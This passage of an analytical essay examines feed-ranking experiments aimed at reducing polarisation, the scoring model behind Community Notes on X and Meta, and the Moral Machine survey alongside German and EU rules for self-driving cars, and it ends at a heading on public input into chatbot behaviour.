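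The algorithms had no significant effect on well-being. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and an average effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. The algorithms also had no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

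Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such an algorithm. Their extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Users who become less polarised may also share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might change what they post. Some European parties adapted their posts to Facebook's 2018 ranking, which makes this last effect plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

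The people who stayed in the experiment may also differ from other users. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. People in the treatment groups were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results may not apply to people who would never install such an extension, or to countries with more than two large parties.

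### Three feeds on Bluesky

Independent researchers usually have to alter a company's feed from outside. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues could write three complete algorithms and compare them in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). *Nature* accepted their plan before they had any results, which made it harder for them to change their hypotheses afterwards.

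The researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed showed the newest posts first. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", also started with predicted engagement, but moved constructive posts up and moved toxic political posts and posts by very frequent posters (those who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the top 1 per cent) down.

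The engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts these increases at roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. People on the engagement feed also perceived more partisan animosity and were worse at judging what others considered acceptable to post. According to a referee's summary in the published peer review, people on the chronological feed felt less animosity themselves.

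The diversified feed had fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. None of the feeds significantly changed how often people liked, shared or wrote moral, emotional or political posts. But because these actions were rare, falls of up to about 50 to 70 per cent are consistent with the data for most kinds of post. A company could lose a third of its engagement with political posts without an experiment like this detecting it. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not hold on a platform with a more even political mix.

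William Brady, who led the study, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) that the team was making no "top-down decision about content itself" and was only making feeds more representative by showing less from extreme users. The ranking formula does not fit that description, because it also penalises toxicity and rewards constructive posts, both of which someone had to define. If the aim were only to represent what people post, the chronological feed did it better. Brady and colleagues report that its mix of content closely matched Bluesky as a whole, while the diversified feed still overrepresented moral and emotional content.

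### Whether less hostility is always better

The polarisation index treats all hostility alike. In the American South in 1960, Black citizens had good reason to feel hostile towards politicians who defended segregation, and a feed that made them less hostile would not have improved anything. People who believe that one party threatens their rights today can object to reducing hostility for the same reason. They may also object that the index counts a loss of affection for their own party as progress.

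Stray and colleagues answer that conflict is a normal part of democracy and that they want to make it constructive rather than eliminate it or impose consensus. Brady and colleagues took a similar view when they rejected a referee's suggestion to call their feed "depolarizing". They did not want feeds full of agreeable political content, and said theirs would still show real disagreement and strong opinions.

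The survey questions give this answer some support because they are about the other party's voters, not its leaders or policies. A person could campaign hard against a party and still become less polarised on this measure. That will not persuade someone who holds voters responsible for what they vote for.

A better argument for the goal is that some hostility comes from mistaken beliefs about opponents. The researchers who designed Challenging Stereotypes cite evidence that people think their opponents hold more extreme and more uniform opinions than they do. Even someone who is sure the other side is wrong should accept correcting this error, because they can keep that view without overestimating how many opponents are extremists. However, the algorithm did not significantly reduce polarisation. The other algorithms did not check whether the hostility they reduced was mistaken, and moving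 an angry post down the feed lowers both justified and unjustified hostility.

### Anger and protest

Critics also worry that these algorithms will bury legitimate protest. The Stanford researchers did not delete any posts, and TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable* describes their aim as countering the amplification of divisive posts without silencing political speech. Users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling further, but few did. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91 per cent, which is not very different from removal for someone trying to reach the public.

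How much anger costs a post depends on the weights. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gave a weight of 1/6 to each of six favoured traits, including telling a personal story, and −1/18 to moral outrage. Suppose a woman posts a furious account of how an insurer treated her, and it scores 0.9 for personal story, 0.9 for moral outrage and 0 for everything else:

score = 0.9 × 1/6 − 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10

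Her post would rank above a neutral one, which would score 0. The same outrage without the story would score −0.05. "Fearmongering", which the classifier's makers define as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue, has a weight of −1/6. An accurate warning about a real danger could therefore score −0.15, lower than the outrage alone, if the classifier gave it 0.9 for fearmongering and 0 for everything else.

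The eight-factor scale raises a similar problem because it counts opposition to bipartisanship as a threat to democracy. Campaigners against slavery often refused to compromise with its defenders, and were right to. A post that only rejects compromise falls below the four-factor threshold, but one that also expressed distrust, dislike and a wish to keep away from the other side would meet it.

Bernstein and colleagues take the objection seriously, citing the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised groups lack equal access to public debate and need spaces of their own to find a voice. Ranking by engagement connects like-minded people, which can help such groups form, but it can also help those who harass them. Bernstein and colleagues ask when a feed should demote speech that increases partisan animosity and when it should amplify it, but leave the question open.

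### Whether hostility leads to antidemocratic acts

The case for reducing polarisation is much stronger if hostility leads people to support violence or accept stolen elections. Stray and colleagues cite studies that link polarisation to intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and political violence. They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find little evidence linking it to weaker democratic norms or violence.

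In 2023 David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood reported experiments in which changing how people felt about the other party did not change their support for democratic norms. The same year, Voelkel and colleagues found in experiments that exercises which reliably reduced partisan dislike did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic candidates or for partisan violence. Surveys often find partisan dislike and undemocratic attitudes together, but something else, such as a hostile political leader, could be encouraging both.

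The six-month experiment found no fall in support for violence, but it could have missed one. A change of 0.03 standard deviations in polarisation would probably produce an even smaller change in support for violence, too small for the survey to detect. These studies also measured attitudes, and a change in the average attitude may reveal little about the very few people who commit political violence.

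Someone who doubts the link could still accept the narrower objective of demoting posts that support violence or the rejection of election results. More people would probably agree to that than to reducing dislike in general, but it might do little to reduce polarisation. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw more partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased treatment of facts felt colder towards the other party. Seeing more support for violence did not predict colder feelings.

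Hostility may also be worth reducing because it spoils friendships and makes people angry and sad. The link to violence would then matter less, but the problem would also be less urgent, and a company would have a weaker reason to alter what voters read during an election.

### Who may choose the goal for voters

Participants in these experiments agreed to let researchers change their feeds. A platform that reranked political posts for everyone would probably not ask for consent, and its owner might favour one party. The experiments offer limited reassurance about partisan bias, since the effect on polarisation was similar for Democrats and Republicans in both the X study and the six-month experiment. People might also lose interest in politics if their feeds were calmer. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in interest in the campaign, but they had only 1,614 answers to that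 question.

Stanford HAI argues that no feed is neutral, because one that maximises engagement already favours individual enjoyment and stimulation over other values. This is a good answer to anyone who defends the current ranking as neutral, but it does not show that a company has the authority to pick a different value. A chronological feed also requires far fewer judgements about political speech than a classifier for moral outrage does.

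Bernstein and colleagues argue that making values explicit would let users, researchers and civil society groups debate them. They do not want a single chief executive to choose the values, and suggest combining democratic participation with a bill of rights. They also suggest letting users opt in to a "prodemocratic feed". Members of Stray's team are now building open-source software that will offer feeds of this kind to Bluesky users.

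Letting users choose how their feed is ranked removes most of the objection for those who do. But people who pick a calmer feed are probably less hostile than average already, and few users change their settings, so most voters will get the company's default ranking.

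## Community Notes and approval from opposing camps

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with one another, so designers don't have to define a good post or choose an outcome to pursue. Facebook's managers, by contrast, chose well-being as their goal, and the researchers who reranked political feeds chose less hostility. One algorithm in Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment used a language model to predict which posts supporters of both American parties would value. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses ratings from real people.

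### How a note reaches the public

X, then called Twitter, launched the system in 2021. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The public cannot see the note at this stage.

X recalculates the scores of all notes about once an hour. If a note passes, X waits another 30 to 60 minutes for more ratings and then displays it under the post. Later ratings can still remove it until X locks its status two weeks after it was created. Most notes never pass and keep the label "Needs More Ratings". X publishes its scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can check much of this.

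### How the score separates approval from viewpoint

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by Stanford researchers and members of X's Community Notes team, describe the main model. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

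The overall mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor is the rater's position on a line, where people are closer together the more similarly they have rated the same notes. The software has no information about anyone's politics, but the line mostly matches the divide between left and right.

The note factor records which end of the line the note appeals to. The product of the rater's and note's factors raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

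The software chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, while penalizing large numbers. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so when viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model tends to attribute that support to the factors and keep the intercept low. A note usually gets a high intercept only if people on both sides like it.

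*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives X's current conditions for displaying a note. The note's intercept must be at least 0.40, and its factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line, among other checks. Since late 2025, X has also run another model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

### Two notes with the same average rating

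Suppose raters in camp A have a factor of 0.5 and raters in camp B have a factor of −0.5. Everyone is equally generous, so the rater intercepts are 0, and the overall mean is 0.2. Each of two notes receives 100 ratings:

| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 80 raters, average 1.0 | 50 raters, average 0.8 |
| Camp B | 20 raters, average 0 | 50 raters, average 0.8 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
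| Note factor | 1.0 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

These values reproduce the ratings exactly, leaving the penalties aside:

partisan note, camp A: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 1.0) = 1.0

partisan note, camp B: 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−0.5 × 1.0) = 0

shared note, either camp: 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + (±0.5 × 0) = 0.8

The intercept depends on the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, which is 0.5 for the partisan note, and not on how many people from each camp rate the note. If another 720 people from camp A rated the partisan note "helpful", its overall average would rise to 0.98, but its intercept would stay at 0.3. With X's penalties, the intercepts would be about 0.29 and 0.55, and the result would be the same.

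The limit on the note factor excludes some notes whose intercept is high enough for display. If camp A rated a note 1.0 on average and camp B rated it 0.4, its intercept would be 0.5, which is high enough. But its factor would be 0.6, which is above the limit, so X would not display it.

### What displayed notes achieve

The notes X displays seem mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. Sources on vaccines are unusually good, so notes about breaking news may be less accurate.

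Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes also reduce reshares of the posts they correct by 45 to 62 per cent. But a note appears on average 26 hours after the post, and roughly 80 per cent of the post's engagement has usually happened by then. If a post would have had 1,000 reshares and 800 came before the note, cutting the remaining 200 by 45 to 62 per cent would prevent 90 to 124, or about a tenth of the total. This may be why another study found that introducing the system did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

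Companies can partly make up for the delay by contacting people who already saw the post. Meta notifies users who reposted or commented on a post that later receives a note. In July 2026 Elon Musk said that X would send direct messages about such posts (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you*).

### Notes that never appear

Of the 1.85 million notes written on X by January 2025, 7.9 per cent had "helpful" status, 4 per cent had been judged unhelpful, and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. Many of the unseen notes probably did not deserve to be shown. But the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites a study which found that users never saw the note in 74 per cent of cases where someone had proposed an accurate one for a misleading post.

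Some notes fail only because too few people rate them. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the intercept works like nine extra ratings that count against the note. If a is the intercept a note would eventually reach and k is its number of ratings, then:

intercept = a × k / (k + 9)

A note with an eventual intercept of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Requiring more ratings protects against approval based on a few lucky or coordinated early ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the intercept, and found that a third would pass if they kept receiving similar ratings. Many won't, because raters move on to newer posts.

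Laprevotte suggests displaying a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already displayed. The measures include support and opposition in each camp. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had displayed. Among raters whom X had sampled at random, 86 per cent of verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 91 per cent for those X had displayed. When both rules accepted a note, the new rule typically did so 0.9 hours sooner, a small improvement on a delay of 26 hours.

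Other notes fail because the camps disagree about them. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by keyword and found large differences between topics:

| Topic | Notes that X displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

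People may also write worse notes about immigration than about scams, so the table does not show how many good notes the rule blocked. The rule must still block some, because if people in one camp believe that election officials, journalists and researchers are all lying, an accurate note that cites them may never win that camp's support, however many ratings it gets.

Anyone can publish a false claim without approval from the opposing camp, but a Community Note correcting it needs that approval. When the camps disagree about the note, the claim appears without it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate, so readers who are used to seeing notes may trust a post more because it has none.

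Defenders reply that a correction does little good if people reject it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) presents Community Notes as a way to reach people who would dismiss an official correction or never see it. This is a good reason to require approval from both camps before displaying a note as the crowd's verdict, but a weaker reason for a company to rely on such notes alone.

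### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own system, the Community Writer, now produces 52 per cent of the notes that X displays. DiResta and two colleagues (2026) point out in *Briefing* that outsiders had not previously known that X operated the six accounts behind most published notes. In June 2026 those accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, and raters approved about 3,600 of them.

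DiResta and colleagues object that the system was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X, which has now reclaimed much of that power. Miller and colleagues answer that users still decide which notes appear, that users' requests and posts determine what the AI writers work on, and that AI notes add to human ones. Raters can reject anything the Community Writer proposes, but they cannot approve a note that nobody has written, so whoever writes most of the notes has a lot of influence over which claims receive one.

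Adding more writers also does not solve the shortage of ratings. The share of notes that need more ratings is 88 per cent, and DiResta and colleagues report that it has hardly changed in three years.

### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce community notes, which it built using X's published code. A fact-checker's verdict could reduce a post's distribution, but a note does not. Volunteers can also add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not rate.

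By September 2026, Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor, and that it is hard to tell from such figures whether the notes work. For example, the number of people who saw a note leaves out everyone who saw the misleading post before the note appeared.

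For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned politics. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. The rule selects notes that both camps find helpful, and people can find a note helpful for reasons other than its accuracy.

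Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public could not see the notes during the test and that professional fact-checking continued. A network of 47 fact-checking organisations asked Meta not to use the test as a step towards replacing them.

### Whether one line can describe a country's divisions

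The model places everyone on a single line, but people can disagree in several unrelated ways. For example, two left-wing voters may have opposite views of public health agencies. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether adding lines would improve the model, using 212.9 million ratings from X. A second line improved its predictions of ratings that were not used to fit it, while a third made almost no difference. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second line as a measure of trust in institutions.

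They found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5 per cent of those that divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model would not be enough to get the latter displayed, because their intercepts were low with or without it. X would also have to change its rule for displaying notes. Requiring agreement across both divides would block more notes, while accepting agreement across either would let more through, and the model cannot determine which rule is better.

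A single line can also make the system display notes it should not. Suppose a country's two main parties disagree about taxes but share a prejudice against a small ethnic minority. If the line reflects the tax dispute, a note that repeats the prejudice could win approval from both sides. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns of this risk and advises extreme caution in countries where political violence has complicated causes. An expert told the Board that the line might even reflect whether contributors like memes or a particular football star, if that best explained their ratings.

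Selvam and colleagues reply that with extra lines, the system might reward agreement between people who differ over writing style or humour, and that one line has worked because it captures the main political divide. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which X's line matched left and right. This is reassuring where left and right are the main divide, but less so where religion, caste or language matters more. In its response, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta says it will consider the Board's criteria but does not commit to leaving out any particular kind of country.

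Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is too few ratings. X displayed 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek, against 10.9 per cent of all notes, but Greek notes received only about half as many ratings. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek rate was 11.7 per cent. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment. Recruiting more raters would probably help most of these communities more than changing the formula.

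### Raters who coordinate

Requiring approval from both camps makes cheating harder, because like-minded accounts cannot simply outvote everyone else, but cheating is still possible. Columbia Journalism Review describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked its 160,000 subscribers to rate a note correcting one of the channel's posts as "not helpful". The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The request may not have caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

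Groups can also try to promote notes. In simulations with real data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift as many as 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold. They tested only the main model, without X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. After this research, X added a check that uses ratings from contributors it has asked to rate a note. If those ratings are much less favourable than the overall score, X does not display the note.

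Most defences against manipulation have drawbacks. Higher thresholds and stricter identity checks would also delay good notes or exclude honest volunteers. Laprevotte's rule would make it harder for a group to suppress a note but easier to promote one.

### When the camps never agree

Even with more ratings, better safeguards and a second line, some accurate notes would still lack support from both sides. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed to the Oversight Board that platforms give certified fact-checkers a fast lane, for instance by approving their notes automatically or giving their votes more weight. Readers would quickly see more of the accurate notes. But the company would have to decide whose judgement to trust, and many people who distrust fact-checkers would reject the result.

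*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feed that would promote material its communities agree on (bridging) and, where they remain divided, give each a fair share of attention (balancing). Labels would show which communities accept a post and which dispute it. Balancing suits disputes about values, such as how many immigrants a country should admit. It works badly for a false claim about how officials counted votes, because giving each camp a fair share of attention would present the claim and its correction as two opinions.

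## The Moral Machine survey and rules for self-driving cars

Community Notes is designed to find agreement between opposing camps, usually within one country. The researchers who built the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, looked for agreement across the world on whom a self-driving car should spare if it cannot avoid killing someone. Respondents strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, but German and EU law forbid carmakers to build that preference into their cars.

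### How the survey worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants saw a car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Participants clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not answer that both groups mattered equally.

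A session had 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The last dilemma was completely random. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of one attribute while averaging over the others. For age, the result was:

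effect = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared = 0.49

Each of these dilemmas compared a younger group with an older one, so the shares of cases in which visitors spared each group add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time.

An effect of 0.49 does not show how many people held the preference. It could mean that everyone spared the younger group three times in four, or that 49 per cent of people always did so and the rest ignored age. The size of the effect also depends on the survey's design. According to the supplement to Awad and colleagues' paper, the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would halve if the site had also shown an equal number of dilemmas in which both groups were of the same kind.

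### What people agreed on

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was somewhat weaker than the other two. Their weakest preference was for staying on course, which they chose about 53 per cent of the time (an effect of 0.06). They also tended to spare women, pedestrians, and people who were fit, had high status or were crossing legally.

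Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. These characteristics slightly changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any.

Awad and colleagues then sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had weaker preferences for the young and for people of high status. Both preferences were stronger in the Southern cluster, which contained Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. That cluster also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

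*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces scores from the Moral Machine website for four countries. On each preference, the weakest of 117 countries scores 0 and the strongest scores 1:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
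| High status over low | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japanese visitors may have preferred to spare the larger group even though Japan scored 0.00. If effects ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, visitors from a country with a score of 0 would still spare the larger group 65 per cent of the time. The paper uses these scores to audit language models that control robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. This extension is doubtful because someone who would spare a child in a crash may still want a robot to help an older person first.

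People in more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young. Awad and colleagues thought this difference could be an important obstacle to universal rules, because those two preferences are probably the ones that matter most for policy. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing high-status people. These are correlations between national averages, so they do not show what caused anyone's answers.

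A later study on the same website, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley, in which one person's death would save five. The 70,000 participants accepted the sacrifice most often when it meant diverting the trolley and least often when it meant pushing someone into its path. That order was the same in every country, although the strength of the preferences varied. Facebook users' views of harmful posts follow a similar pattern across countries.

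### Who answered

Respondents chose to visit the website and were not representative of their countries. About 70 per cent of those who gave their details were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. That is reassuring, but reweighting assumes that people who took the survey think like people with the same characteristics who did not. The researchers did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

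Some national samples were also small. The smallest had 101 people. If each completed one session, they would have faced 202 dilemmas about age, and chance alone could move that country's age effect by about 0.12 in either direction.

Any worldwide average also depends on how much weight each country gets. The main results give more influence to countries with many visitors to the survey website, such as the United States and Russia. Equal weights would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weights based on population would give China and India far more than any other country. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on social choice, treats each country in the data as a single voter.

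### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine could not detect a wish for equality because it forced people to choose between groups. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program cars. Some had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except the number of lives.

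In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording of the survey questions. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third was worded as treating lives equally. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had run another study with more neutral wording, in which 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. But on half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and a narrow majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

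The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each attribute after finishing their dilemmas. A visitor could choose equality by leaving the slider in the middle. Most still favoured sparing humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally. Equality was the most common answer on gender, fitness and social status, although on status the same visitors had tended to spare high-status people in the dilemmas.

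Both methods therefore suggest that people do not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. Their results on age conflict, and neither is conclusive. The sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. Bigman and Gray's participants came from only two countries. Someone can also want cars to ignore age but choose to save the child if forced to pick.

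Other features of the dilemmas also affect people's answers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies in the United States and Denmark, modelled on the Moral Machine, in which people tended to protect whichever side they had imagined themselves on. The Moral Machine also told visitors exactly who would die, which no car could know. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey that included uncertain outcomes, in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this led to the best result.

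### Why the German commission ruled out age

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop, to propose ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed with most Moral Machine visitors that a car should protect people before animals. But its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

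The commission based its reasoning on human dignity, which the German constitution protects. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The judges held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission likewise said that nobody has a duty to die for someone else.

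The commission was more open to programming that reduces the number of people hurt, provided it lowers everyone's risk equally. Suppose a car must hit either one person or three, and you are equally likely to be any of the four. Your risk of death is 1/4 if the car spares the larger group and 3/4 if it spares the smaller one. Everyone has reason to prefer sparing the larger group before they know where they will be standing. The commission compared such programming to vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

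A rule based on age shifts risk from one age group to another. If a car must hit either a young person or an old one and the choice is random, each has a 1/2 chance of being hit. If the car always spares the young person, that person's chance falls to 0 and the old person's rises to 1.

The commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several. Some members thought a car might be allowed to save as many people as possible when all of them were already in danger, but the commission could not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study. A large majority of Moral Machine visitors preferred to save more lives, but they did not have to explain when this would justify killing someone who was otherwise safe.

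### The case for sparing the young

The main argument for considering age is that a child who dies usually loses more years of life than an older person does. Suppose a child would live another 70 years and an older person another 10. Choosing at random which of them to spare loses 40 years of life on average, while sparing the child loses 10.

The argument also has a reply to the charge of unfairness, since everyone who grows old was once young. Suppose a person faces the same small risk, p, of being in such a crash once as a child and once in old age. The expected loss over their lifetime is:

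random choice: (p × ½ × 70) + (p × ½ × 10) = 40p years

sparing the young: (p × 0 × 70) + (p × 1 × 10) = 10p years

Someone who lived their whole life under the age rule would therefore gain from it. People do not move between male and female or rich and poor the way they move from young to old, so the argument does not support preferences about gender or status.

However, a person who is already old when the rule begins gets only the disadvantage, as their expected loss rises from 5p to 10p years. Counting remaining years would also favour healthy people over those with a terminal illness, who may never have benefited from such a rule. Many people also believe that everyone has an equal right to protection, however long they have left to live. These objections are good reasons not to adopt an age rule merely because it is popular, though they do not show that such a rule must be wrong.

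### The law in 2026

Germany turned the commission's main conclusions into law. The government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required cars to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The act dates from July 2021, according to Bundestag papers.

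The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid cars from prioritizing their occupants over people outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 rules in March 2026. Neither the German provision nor the EU one specifies whether a car should spare the larger group.

A ban on weighing lives by age is a constraint that a car can satisfy while still putting some age groups at greater risk. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by not detecting their age at all. But in 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested software for detecting pedestrians and found that it missed children considerably more often than adults. To check whether cars protect people equally, a regulator would have to measure such errors by age, even though the car is not allowed to use age in its decisions.

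### What a majority can justify

Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare humans over pets, and the German commission reached the same view from constitutional principles, so a carmaker can adopt that rule with some confidence.

The preference for high status shows why majority support is not enough to justify a rule. On average, visitors spared executives over homeless people, but the researchers themselves reject this preference as a basis for programming cars. When visitors could state their preference directly, they tended to choose equality, so their choices in the dilemmas may have reflected a prejudice they would not defend.

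Elderly people, whom a rule favouring the young would put at greater risk, had little influence on the survey's results about age. Older respondents also favoured the young, but "older" meant roughly the oldest quarter of a mostly young sample, so many of them were probably not elderly. Even an accurate poll would not settle whether a majority may give a minority less protection. Constitutional rights exist partly to prevent that, and the objection would still apply if the majority were larger or more international.

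The differences between countries also don't show that each country should program its own cars. *The Relativistic Car* explains that when two cultures disagree about whether an action is right, a moral relativist can say that each is correct for its own members, while a universalist must say that one of them is mistaken. A relativist would still have to decide which group's morality counts. France is in the Southern cluster and Germany is in the Western one, so a car that followed the local cluster's preferences would switch rules at the border, even though many people within each country disagree with each other.

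Governments can still use the survey to see which decisions they will have to explain. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash if a car that ignores age kills children to save adults. Carmakers can reduce that risk without ranking people's lives. The German commission wanted cars to drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise, and the EU rules require manufacturers to consider how vulnerable other road users are. People can support a car that slows down near a school whether they would always spare the child or never consider age.

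## Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Carmakers could ignore the Moral Machine's results, and lawmakers overruled some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave, and did more with the answers. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and OpenAI used them to revise its published rules. Participants in both projects agreed on a great deal, but staff still had to choose the questions and decide what to do when answers conflicted.

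### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

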